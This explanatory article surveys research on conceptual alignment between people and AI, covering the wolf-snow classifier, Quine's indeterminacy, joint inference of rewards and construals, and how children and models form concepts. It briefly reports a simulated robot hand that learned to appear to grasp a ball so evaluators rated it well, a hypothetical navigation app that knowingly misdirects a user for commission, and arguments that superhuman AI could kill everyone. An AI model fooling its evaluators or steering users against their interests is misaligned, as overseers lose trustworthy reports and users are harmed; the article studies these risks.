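# Conceptual alignment between humans and AI: shared concepts, enriched human concepts and how agreement is measured

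## What it means for people and AI to share a concept

Conceptual alignment is the degree to which a person and an AI system sort things into the same categories, so that a word, an instruction or a value means the same thing to both. It matters because people direct AI systems largely in ordinary language, and an instruction works as intended only if the system applies the words to the things the speaker had in mind. Most research aims to bring AI systems' concepts closer to those people already have. Some newer research examines whether people should also acquire new or sharper concepts to understand and direct the systems they build.

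An image classifier that told wolves from huskies became the stock example of an AI using a human word without sharing the concept behind it. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained it on only 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal's colour or pose. The researchers built a bad classifier on purpose, to find out whether people would notice, though later accounts sometimes present the flaw as an accident. They showed 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, ten of its predictions, of which eight were right. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw the same pictures with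 an explanation of each prediction, 25 mentioned snow and only three still trusted the classifier.

### Words, behaviour and concepts

Here, a concept means a reusable way of grouping things or situations that supports recognition, inference and action, and a word is only the label for it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of what a chess program had learned, gives a definition that is easier to test: a concept is a "unit of knowledge", free of irrelevant detail, that can be passed on to another person or program to help with a task. The paper gives the example of a beak, which anyone who understands the concept can use to identify birds.

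An AI model turns each input into a representation, a pattern of numbers, and researchers have to work out which features of that pattern, if any, function as a concept such as "beak". *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree, and lists "concept(ual) alignment" among its many other names. The two terms are better kept separate, because two systems may arrange the same items in similar patterns but use those patterns differently. Similar representations are therefore evidence of shared concepts, but not proof. Conceptual alignment requires agreement in concepts, not only in words. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* requires concepts with the same name to have the same, or similar enough, semantics, though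 it is hard to decide how similar is enough.

Agreement in words is the easiest kind to get and the least informative. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) give an example from the history of science in *Concept Alignment*. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist both use the word "motion", but Aristotelian physics is meant to explain changes of quality, while Newtonian physics is meant to explain the mechanics of projectiles. The two physicists could hardly have a useful conversation about motion.

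A person and a model can give the same answers while using different concepts. The wolf classifier was right about eight pictures in ten, but it relied on snow to identify wolves, so it would have scored perfectly on a test containing only wolves in snow and huskies on grass.

People and AI can also share concepts without sharing any words. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Researchers nevertheless found familiar chess concepts in its network. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) gives the example of putting the opponent in check. Shared concepts don't guarantee the same behaviour, however. Schut and colleagues conjecture that AlphaZero and human masters play differently partly because people, unlike AlphaZero, approach a position with settled expectations about which concepts are relevant to it.

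### Quine's rabbit

The worry that a shared word may stand for different concepts is older than machine learning. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave it its best-known form in 1960, when he imagined a linguist among speakers of a wholly unknown language. When a rabbit runs past, one of them says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. The speaker says yes when a rabbit is present and no when the animal is, for example, an owl.

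All of this fits the guess, but it fits others equally well. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and the speaker's pattern of assent would be the same for each. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit points at those things too. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as that one does not help either, because the question presupposes a translation of "same", and a translator can always keep the rabbit-part reading by translating "same" differently. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses, Quine held that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is correct, which is a stronger claim than that meaning is hard to discover.

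*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2026) compares the wolf classifier to the linguist, because nothing in its training pictures showed that the label belonged to the animal and not to the snow. The comparison holds only partly, since one photograph of a husky in snow is enough to separate "wolf" from "snow", whereas no photograph could separate a rabbit from its undetached parts. The classifier lacked the right examples, and children face the same shortage. *Word learning as category formation* points out that a child who hears "dog" applied to the family pet could take it for that pet's name, or for a word for pets, poodles, mammals or animals generally. Further examples can remove this ordinary kind of uncertainty, which makes it philosophically milder than Quine's. In practice it is more serious, since people who disagree about rabbits and rabbit parts will still act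 alike, while a system that has confused wolves with snow will not act as its users expect.

People understand one another most of the time, partly because they make similar guesses about what words mean. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes Quine's observation that a working linguist assumes a short expression refers to an enduring object that moves as a whole against its background. A bias like this can help a speaker and listener understand each other if they share it, even if it has no objective basis, as Quine thought. Shared biology rules out other misunderstandings. For example, Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024) note in *Mind Melds* that no one's "blue" extends into the ultraviolet, because no human sees ultraviolet light.

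Listeners also reason about speakers from an early age. In *How young children integrate information sources to infer the meaning of words* (Bohn, Tessler and colleagues, 2021), two- to five-year-olds watched a storybook character use a made-up word in front of a familiar object, such as a duck, and an unfamiliar one. A child can infer that a speaker who wanted the duck would have said "duck". The child can also consider which object is new to the speaker, and how sure they themselves are of the familiar object's name. A model that combined all three considerations explained 79 per cent of the variance in the choices of 220 children, and was overwhelmingly better supported by the data than versions that left one out.

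Language may even produce some of the agreement it relies on. Suffill and colleagues asked 129 students to arrange unfamiliar shapes on a screen by similarity. Two of the three groups had first practised matching the shapes. One of these heard a nonsense name with each shape, "talp" or "gek" depending on its category, and the other heard white noise. The students who heard the names later produced arrangements more like one another's, although the two categories were easy to tell apart by eye and the names gave no information beyond what the pictures showed. An AI model that learns from human text gets vast numbers of such labels, but without the body, childhood or shared surroundings that narrow down a person's guesses about what they mean.

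### "Functionally equivalent" communication

Rane and colleagues based their 2024 proposal on this difference. They argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. Their goal is for communication with an AI system in natural language to become "functionally equivalent" to communication among people. A system that met this goal would make fewer of the mistakes that no human would make. Their gravest example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian. They attribute the death to the system having no concept of a person crossing the street away from a crosswalk.

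They consider language vital to conceptual alignment but not sufficient for it. They take from Quine the lesson that being able to hold a conversation does not prove access to the other party's concepts. They also adopt the developmental psychologist Susan Carey's idea that children first learn words as placeholders, which slowly fill with meaning. An AI system would fill in its placeholders by linking words to images, sounds and physical action. They cite as an example PaLM-E, a robotics model that starts from a language model and adds data from a robot's sensors. Conversation would correct the remaining differences, just as a sentence can clear up the confusion when one person is thinking of a red apple and the other of a green one. They are cautious about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's rankings of its behaviour, because nobody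 knows how it affects the model's concepts or whether it makes them more human.

The appeal to Quine gives this only limited support. If assent and dissent don't settle what a word refers to, then matching words to pictures doesn't settle it either, since a picture of a rabbit is also a picture of rabbit parts. Images and actions do help with the milder problem about wolves and snow. That is a good enough practical reason to want them, and it doesn't depend on Quine being right.

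It is also unclear whose communication an AI system's should be equivalent to, because people differ among themselves. Rane and colleagues concede this for "love" and "democracy". In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023), a Google DeepMind researcher, gives the example of *jeong*, a Korean word for an affection that is more than liking and less than love, never romantic, and slow to grow. She says she would have to explain a good deal of Korean culture to convey it properly. People differ even on technical terms. They seldom pick the same word for the same computer function, according to earlier studies cited by Kabbach and Herbelot (2021) in *Avoiding Conflict*.

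Rane and colleagues propose setting a minimum level of understanding based on evidence about people. Cognitive scientists would find out how much understanding of a concept people commonly share, and designers would require AI systems to have at least that much, as one could expect of a "reasonable human agent". Someone from a region without apples would fall below the minimum for "apple" but could say so and learn, so Rane and colleagues include the ability to adapt in conversation in the standard.

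Kabbach and Herbelot doubt that communication requires similar concepts. To represent speakers with different backgrounds, they used models that derive word meanings from different collections of text. They found that they could often align two such models by selecting dimensions that did not correlate with each other. They conclude that successful communication depends more on avoiding conflict than on maximising agreement. Because models of word statistics differ greatly from human speakers, this result shows only how communication might work, not how people manage it. Kabbach and Herbelot also acknowledge that their notion of compatibility risks being empty if any overlap at all counts as compatible.

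Even so, "functionally equivalent" looks usable once someone has fixed a task and a group of people, though no single threshold would suit all concepts and all people. One can record how often two people misunderstand each other at that task, how much harm the errors do and how quickly the pair repairs them, then compare the results with those for pairs of a person and an AI system. The rate of agreement alone is not enough, because it leaves out how serious the disagreements are. Two drivers might disagree about one road scene in twenty, always an ambiguous one, while a driving system disagrees with each of them equally often, but about pedestrians in the middle of the road. The rates match, but the system's disagreements are much more dangerous, so the communication is not equivalent.

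### Human-only, shared and machine-only concepts

Matching people is also a limited goal. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour outside the human range may be exactly what is wanted when the aim is discovery. Kim centred her 2022 keynote at the International Conference on Learning Representations on this idea, drawing what humans represent (H) and what machines represent (M) as two overlapping circles. Schut and colleagues write the three regions as H − M, M ∩ H and M − H.

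| Region | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H − M | Only humans have the concept | A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, for the Uber car |
| M ∩ H | Both have it | Check, for chess players and AlphaZero |
| M − H | Only machines have it | Whatever lay behind AlphaGo's move 37 |

The Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match in which it beat the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators found the move very strange, and it turned the game. It is the usual illustration of a machine-only concept, though a surprising move is weak evidence for one, because superhuman play can also come from sheer computing power, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests only that AlphaGo may have had some general concept that prompted the move.

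The borders between the regions are less sharp than they look in the drawing. Hewitt and colleagues assume, but do not demonstrate, that even concepts that seem to lie in the overlap, such as the sentiment of a text, would prove on close inspection to differ between people and machines. The regions also depend on which people and which system one compares, and they change, since a machine-only concept becomes a shared one as soon as somebody learns it.

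### Three claims that can fail separately

The case for work on conceptual alignment rests on three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One reason for people and AI to share concepts is that values depend on concepts. Rane and colleagues give the example of a young child who sees the same amount of juice poured into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and believes the tall glass holds more. An adult and this child may both want fair shares but disagree about what is fair because their concepts differ. The example doesn't show that shared concepts must always come first. If the adult lets the child choose a glass, both will be content, the child because they think they got more and the adult because they know the shares are equal. The claim is strongest where a system must infer what people want from what they do, because a system that misunderstands their concepts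 will also misjudge what they want.

Another claim is that agreement in concepts can be measured. Task performance can't serve as the measure, because object recognition models that perform better often match human judgements worse, according to research that Muttenthaler and colleagues review. A useful measure would have to predict where a person and a system will disagree on cases new to both, such as whether a husky in snow is a wolf. If measures that look good on familiar cases regularly failed to do that, it would be evidence against the claim.

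The last claim is about conceptual enrichment, which means giving people new or sharper concepts so that they can better understand or direct AI systems. Kim argues that people must expand what they know in order to align machines with their values. This claim could be false even if the other two are true, because it might be easier to change the machine, or to explain it in words people already have. A fair test is whether people who have learned a new concept predict or steer a system better than people who spent the same time on an ordinary explanation.

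## How a mismatch in concepts leads to errors about values

Someone standing in a bicycle lane probably hasn't noticed it, but an observer could conclude that the person wants a bicycle to hit them. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* to introduce a formal version of the claim that values depend on concepts, for systems that infer what people want from their actions.

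### Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning is a standard method for this kind of inference. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program has a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches a demonstrator and estimates the reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. Unlike plain copying, this lets the observer make predictions about new situations. For example, an observer who has inferred from meals at home that someone dislikes spinach can predict that they will avoid it in a restaurant.

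In the Bayesian version, the observer starts with a prior probability P(R) for each possible reward function R. It then updates on the path ζ, the sequence of situations and actions it has seen:

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) × P(R) / P(ζ)

The term P(ζ | R) is the probability of the path if R were the demonstrator's true reward function. To calculate it, the observer needs the transition dynamics T, which describe what each action leads to, such as which doors open. The observer works out how likely a nearly optimal planner with reward R and dynamics T would be to take each action in the path, then multiplies these probabilities. Dividing by P(ζ) makes the results add up to one.

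The weak point is T, because the observer assumes that the demonstrator plans with the observer's own T. People usually plan with a construal, a simplified picture of the situation that may leave out real features. Mark Ho and colleagues (2022) theorize that people choose a construal by weighing how well it would let them act against the effort of holding it in mind. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theory with a driver overtaking on a highway. The driver has to think about the car ahead and the car in the passing lane, but thinking about a car parked at the roadside would add effort without changing the plan, so a sensible driver leaves it out.

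Rane and colleagues therefore have the observer infer the reward and the construal together. With T̃ for the dynamics as the demonstrator construes them, the formula becomes:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

The observer now calculates how probable the path would be for someone who wanted R and planned with T̃. It can explain a detour by what the person wanted or by what they believed was possible, whereas the standard formula allows only the first explanation.

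### Alice and the unlocked building

In the paper's main example, Alice wants coffee. She much prefers a bakery that sells her favourite pastry to a fast-food franchise where she would have to queue and overpay. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't know this, so she walks to the franchise. The standard observer knows about the building, assumes that Alice does too, and concludes that she prefers the franchise. The joint observer also considers the possibility that she prefers the bakery but thinks she can't get to it.

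Invented numbers can illustrate how much the two observers' estimates differ. Suppose both start by thinking Alice is equally likely to prefer either shop, and the joint observer also gives an even chance that she knows about the building. Suppose also that 95 per cent of the time she goes to the shop her preference and beliefs point to. After one walk to the franchise, the standard observer puts the probability that she prefers the bakery at 5 per cent, and the joint observer puts it at 34 per cent. The joint observer still wrongly favours the franchise, but with less confidence. Three of the four combinations of preference and knowledge would send Alice to the franchise, and she prefers the bakery in only one of those three. Watching her make the same walk every day wouldn't help, because the joint observer's estimate would settle at one third.

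Seeing Alice in another district helps the joint observer. If she goes to the franchise on two visits to the courtyard, and to the bakery in a district where both shops are on the open street, the joint observer's estimate rises to about 90 per cent. The standard observer's estimate is still 5 per cent, because it has seen two visits to the franchise and one to the bakery. The joint observer can learn her preference from the walk on the open street, where the unlocked building makes no difference. Given that preference, it can infer from the other two walks what she doesn't know.

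### The simulations and the human study

Rane and colleagues tested the two observers in a similar setup, using grid mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Three-by-three blocks of blue squares represented buildings. Most of the squares were dark and impassable, but some blocks had light blue "notches" that a traveller could walk through. Each simulated demonstrator either understood the notches or treated every block as solid, and preferred either the pink or the yellow goal. This gave four scenarios, each run on three mazes.

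The two observers did equally well when the demonstrator understood notches. In the scenario that matches Alice's, the demonstrator preferred pink but reached it in only one of the three mazes. The joint observer inferred this preference correctly, while the standard observer concluded with high confidence that yellow was worth more.

The researchers then showed replays of the same paths to 100 people. For each demonstrator, participants answered true or false on whether the person had realised they could walk through notches and whether the person preferred the pink goal.

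| Demonstrator | Participants who inferred the preference correctly | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| Does not understand notches, prefers pink | 70% | 0.00004 |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% | 4 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Does not understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% | 4 × 10⁻²⁷ |

The second row matters most because the standard observer gave the wrong answer there and most people gave the right one. The paper also reports that people's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint model's and at 0.757 with the reward-only model's. Each correlation uses only four points, one per scenario, which is too few to establish that one model fits people better than the other.

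The instructions also helped participants by explaining that notches can be hard to see, that the people in the mazes might not be paying attention to them, and that everyone heads for their preferred colour if they think they can reach it. So most people can use a construal to explain someone's path once they know that construals differ, but the study didn't test whether they would think of it unprompted. Even with the help, 30 in 100 misread the demonstrator who resembled Alice.

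### How large the error can be

The paper also puts a limit on the damage that ignoring construals can do. It adapts a theorem from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*:

performance gap ≤ γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × d

The performance gap is the difference in total reward, on the real task, between the behavior an observer learns when it models the construal and the behavior it learns when it doesn't. The discount γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and |R|max is the size of the largest reward in a single step. The mismatch d is the largest total difference between the real and construed dynamics for any action in any situation, where the total is the sum of the absolute differences in the outcomes' probabilities and can't exceed 2. For example, if the demonstrator's only error is to put the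 probability of one of two outcomes 0.01 too high, and therefore the other 0.01 too low, d is 0.02.

With a discount of 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, the bound is 90 times d. A mismatch of 0.02 gives a bound of 1.8, and a mismatch of 0.2 gives 18. Total reward in such a task lies between −10 and 10, so no gap can be larger than 20, and the bound is uninformative once d exceeds about 0.22. Alice assigns probability 0 to being able to walk through a building when the true probability is 1, so d is 2 and the bound is 180.

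An upper bound allows for a large gap but doesn't prove that there is one. Rane and colleagues call the bound tight and infer that the risk "grows rapidly" with the discount, the reward and the mismatch. Viano and colleagues' example of tightness has a gap of γ/(1 − γ) × d, which with the same numbers comes to 0.18 and 1.8, each a tenth of the bound. The example shows that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, but not that it can come close to the bound.

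The theorem also describes a somewhat different situation. In the work of Viano and colleagues, the expert's environment differs from the learner's, whereas Alice walks through the same city that the observer knows and only plans with a poorer map of it. Extending the theorem to her requires a further argument, which the 2023 paper doesn't include. The claim that ignoring construals does real damage therefore depends on the simulations.

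In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a more worrying result about the inferred reward itself. However small the error in the assumed dynamics, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all possible behaviour in the same order. At a distance of 0.5, the two rewards are almost unrelated.

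This is compatible with the bound, under which a small mismatch can do only limited harm. The bound concerns how well the learner performs on the task at hand, and a learner can imitate someone well for entirely wrong reasons. These reasons matter when a system applies the inferred reward somewhere new, which was the method's attraction. Skalse and Abate's theorem describes a worst case, though. It relies on considering every possible reward function, and they suggest that ruling some out in advance might avoid the problem.

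### From mazes to drivers, robots and feedback

The mazes leave out most of what makes the problem hard. The demonstrators' construals differed in only one way, which the researchers wrote into the model by hand. As they acknowledge, real situations have countless features that a person might consider or ignore.

It is also doubtful that Alice lacks a concept. She knows what an unlocked building is but doesn't know that this building is unlocked. A demonstrator who treats light and dark squares as the same kind of thing comes closer to having a different concept. The formula represents both cases as a mistaken T̃, but a single sentence would correct Alice's mistake, while someone without the concept would need to be taught it. Most of the paper's real-life examples resemble Alice's case, such as people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they qualify.

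When the observer also considers construals, more explanations fit the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favouring the simplest combined explanation is not enough to learn both a person's reward function and how they turn it into behaviour from a single set of data. Something else has to narrow the choice, as the walk on the open street did for Alice.

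Research since 2023 has mostly extended joint inference to beliefs about facts. The model in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers a person's goal and beliefs together at every step, so the beliefs can change as the person looks around. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) represents beliefs as probabilities about where each object is. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the choice of which mental states the model should include, a choice Rane and colleagues made by hand. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) adds people's relationships to the model, which extends it past beliefs about the physical world. A standard model explains a shared meal by each diner's wish to try several dishes, while the extended model also considers the diners' relationship.

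The closest successor to the 2023 paper is work by Banerjee and colleagues, including Ho. They infer what a driver habitually overlooks. Their first experiments, on a simple grid with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice, tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain such behavior by inventing an odd enough reward. The researchers simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice. They gave the standard method the true rewards, then let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust how randomly and how short-sightedly the driver acted. The best fit still produced erratic driving that sometimes missed the goal and largely avoided one of two ice patches that the original driver had crossed about equally often. The researchers picked the scenario to test this, so the result shows that the standard method can fail, but the failure may not be typical.

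They then applied the method to ten real traffic scenes from a dataset released by the driverless-car company Waymo, and recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. However, the drivers' rewards were known in advance, so the method infers what someone overlooks but not what they want. It has not yet been extended to infer both, or tested on human drivers.

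Another way to narrow the choice is to ask the person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table, in demonstrations that pass a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to attend to it. In the paper's model, the probability of a movement depends on the sum, over all features, of βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ. Here φᵢ is the amount of a feature such as closeness to the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently they attended to it. Not caring makes θᵢ zero and not attending makes βᵢ zero. The product is zero in both cases, so no number of such demonstrations can distinguish them.

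The robot therefore looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It names the doubtful feature in a sentence and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such a sentence improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible scores. The learned reward got worse by 0.018 without guidance, and by 0.016 after people had only watched the robot perform the task. These differences are small. The researchers made sure that the sentence always named the right feature, so the study measured the benefit of naming it. Separate simulations tested how well the robot could find the right feature itself.

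The same mistake can arise when people rate an AI system's behaviour instead of demonstrating their own. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked like a grasp, so the evaluators rated it well. A system that treats this rating as a judgement of what the hand actually did learns to hold the hand in front of the ball. A system with a model of what the evaluators believed they saw could attribute the rating to grasping instead.

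In Lang and Forré's theory, people judge behaviour by adding up the features they believe it has, each weighted by how much they like it. Even a perfect account of those beliefs can leave the weights uncertain. For example, if evaluators believed that every grasp they saw on video was also gentle, nobody could tell from their ratings whether they valued the grasp or the gentleness. The uncertainty disappears when the evaluators' beliefs vary enough across videos to cover every combination of features that can occur. The work is theoretical, and Lang and Forré concede that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use.

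### Do concepts have to come first?

The title of the 2023 paper calls concept alignment a "prerequisite" for value alignment, and Rane and colleagues kept that view in their 2024 proposal. The experiments support the narrower claim that the joint observer needs an accurate model of how Alice sees the city. The observer never shares her construal. It knows throughout that the building is unlocked, and it would be less useful to her if it didn't.

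The observer needs this only when it has to learn from what Alice does. It could instead ask her which shop she prefers, and they would then have to agree on little more than what "bakery" means. The claim would be false if a system with no model of how people construe their situation inferred their preferences from behaviour as accurately as a system with such a model, including in cases where those people had overlooked something.

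The formula estimates the reward and the construal together, so it does not put concepts before values. In Ho's theory, values also influence concepts, because people build their construals around what they are trying to do. For example, a driver who doesn't want to overtake has little reason to think about the passing lane.

In *Robert Miles's Shortform*, Miles (2022) raises this kind of dependence as an objection to "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), a research proposal that aims to get AI systems to report truthfully what they know. One attraction of ELK is that a system would only have to learn human concepts. It would answer factual questions about a plan, such as whether a diamond would still be on its pedestal, and people would use their own values to decide whether to go ahead.

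He argues, under the heading *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, that factual questions about familiar situations can't teach a system how to apply the concepts to very unfamiliar situations. When people meet something sufficiently new, they revise their concepts, and how they revise them depends on what they value. Since the training questions leave out values by design, a system could learn all present human concepts perfectly and still not know how people would extend them.

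For example, a ventilator can keep a patient's heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped working. Further measurements of the body couldn't settle whether that patient is dead, because the answer depends partly on what people need the concept of death for, such as deciding when doctors may stop treatment or remove organs. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* makes a related point about medical experiments on pigs. There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to these experiments, but people may still care that it is extended in a way they recognise as their own.

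The argument is strong for concepts like these and weaker for others. Physicists who extended "mass" to objects moving near the speed of light wanted a concept that gave accurate predictions, and they could agree on that goal while disagreeing about nearly everything else. The AXRP podcast episode *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) uses mass as an example of a concept that needs extending, along with the question of whether some new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. Armstrong treats extending concepts to new situations as a research problem in its own right. Miles argues that the solution depends on values but does not prove it, and the degree of dependence probably varies from concept to concept.

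The best reply to Miles accepts that agreement about concepts depends partly on values, and gives up the idea that full agreement about concepts must come first. A system can learn ordinary concepts from ordinary cases, use them to learn something about what people value, and use that to make better guesses about unusual cases. Where it is still unsure, it can leave the decision to people, much as Merker and colleagues' robot does. This would work only if the system can tell when a case is new enough to ask about. The main danger is that it misses such a case and applies the old concept with full confidence. On this view, some agreement about concepts still has to come early, because nobody can express a preference for the bakery to a system that can't tell it from the franchise.

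### Having a concept and caring about it

A system could also get everything about Alice right and still not act in her interest. A navigation app that earned commission from the franchise might infer that she prefers the bakery and doesn't know about the unlocked building, then send her to the franchise anyway. It could even use its accurate model of her construal to predict that she was unlikely to notice.

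Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make this point in *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that training on human writing makes human concepts more prominent in an AI system and makes the system more likely to care about them, but they don't think this helps much. In their view, a model learns about "love" and "kindness" because the facts help it predict text, while its behaviour comes from a complicated mix of other forces that training happened to produce. They compare the improvement to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the typing errors, which raises the odds enormously but still leaves them hopeless. The economist Robin Hanson (2025), replying to the book in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*,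 takes its core argument to be a broader worry that knowing how training shaped a mind reveals little about what that mind will want in other circumstances.

Getting the values nearly right might not be enough either. On another page of the site, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so repeats the same best day forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers skilled enough to get that close could probably avoid the disaster.

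The objection that shared concepts aren't sufficient is compatible with the claim that they are necessary, but it counts against any suggestion that aligning concepts would solve most of the alignment problem. How serious the objection is depends partly on how the system is built. A robot that plans with a reward function inferred from its user acts on that estimate directly, so a better account of the user's concepts should lead to better behaviour. A language model has no separate component where its designers can insert what people want, so the objection applies more strongly to it.

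Shared concepts would still help people who train a model, because they can't reliably reward kindness if the model's concept of it differs from theirs. Whether the model then comes to care about kindness is an empirical question. The monkeys illustrate Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism but aren't evidence for it. Changing a model's concepts and observing its behaviour is a more direct test.

Current models sometimes fail to act on information they have, for reasons that may have nothing to do with whether they care. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) tested six model configurations on household and scheduling tasks in which the participants had different information. Some configurations were good at inferring what another participant believed but not at using it in their plans or completing the task, and others showed the reverse pattern. Each configuration ran only once, so the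 size of the differences is uncertain. The tasks also measured competence, and a model that fails to use what it has inferred about someone may just plan poorly. An indifferent model would be more like the navigation app, which uses information about Alice skilfully but for someone else's benefit.

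## How people and AI systems come to form the same concepts

A child learns the word "dog" from a modest number of conversations, often while looking at a dog, whereas a language model learns it from a vast number of sentences without seeing any dogs. If they still form similar concepts, the model may have picked up the concept from the people who wrote the sentences, or the structure of the world may lead almost any good learner to it. Which explanation is right matters most for things people have never written about, because the model can't copy those concepts from human writing.

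### How children form concepts

Rane and colleagues rely on Carey's theory of Quinian bootstrapping, whose best-known example is counting. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four" without knowing how many things each word stands for. They then learn what "one" means, some months later "two", and later still "three". On Carey's account, they then notice an analogy between the list and the size of a set: each next word means one more thing. The analogy gives a meaning to every number word they can recite, including those they had never used correctly. The words began as placeholders, and their order carried useful information before the children understood them. Carey thinks placeholders get their meaning mainly through analogy, but other researchers have proposed other mechanisms.

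Concepts such as "bird" probably form differently. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people largely agree on which members of a category are better examples of it. They consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, for instance. According to the theory that grew out of this work, people store something like a typical member, the prototype, and judge new cases by their similarity to it. People who have seen different birds will have similar prototypes, so they agree about most birds, but they disagree about cases far from any prototype, such as whether a rug is furniture. The theory doesn't specify which similarities count, so a learner who had seen only wolves in snow could form a prototype that includes snow.

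Words also need some connection to things outside language. Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He compared a system without such a connection to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese characters. Children don't face this problem, because they see, touch and eat apples while other people talk about them.

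Children can learn some words from a handful of examples. In *Natural Latents*, the alignment researchers Wentworth and Lorell (2025) conclude that a baby must do nearly all the work of picking out possible meanings before hearing the word. This fits "dog" better than "seven", because a child may well have grouped dogs together before anyone named them, while on Carey's account the number words help to create the concept.

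### How models form concepts

A language model learns from the contexts in which words appear. In training, it predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct word more probable. "Dog" and "puppy" both appear before "barked" and after "walk the", so similar representations for the two words improve the predictions. Representations can also reflect relations between words. In some models, the difference between the representations of "man" and "king" resembles the difference between those of "woman" and "queen". Rane and colleagues treat such patterns as clues that a model has recovered some human-like structure.

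Other models learn from pictures paired with text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for pictures and another for captions. Training adjusts both networks so that each picture's representation is closer to its own caption's representation than to those of the other captions in the batch. This connects "dog" to the look of dogs, but only as far as the matching task requires. If a batch contained one dog on a beach and one cat on a sofa, the model could use just the beach and the sofa to match the pictures to their captions. Large and varied batches make such shortcuts less useful, but they would not help if nearly every dog in the collection were on a beach.

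Rane and colleagues see a parallel to bootstrapping in Imagen, a Google model that draws pictures from descriptions. Imagen starts with a text encoder, a network already trained to represent words from writing alone, and then learns which pictures go with those representations. They note that, unlike a child's placeholders, these representations are not empty. The parallel is also weak because Imagen's designers kept the text encoder fixed, so training on pictures changed only the part that draws, not how the encoder represented "apple". Parti, a similar model, is a better parallel because its training on pictures also adjusts the text encoder.

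### What human writing passes on

AI systems can learn many human distinctions from text because writers have already made them. A model that learns to predict text about families will separate uncles from cousins, even though nothing about an uncle's appearance suggests the category. It will also learn the inferences people draw, such as that an uncle has a niece or nephew.

Text conveys less of what writers take for granted. People seldom write that a banana is yellow or that a cup will fall if let go, and someone who mentions a banana's colour may do so because it is green. A model can often infer such facts from indirect evidence, but how often people mention something is a poor guide to how common it is. Text also leaves out most of the practice behind a concept, so a description of riding a bicycle contains little of what a rider's body has learned.

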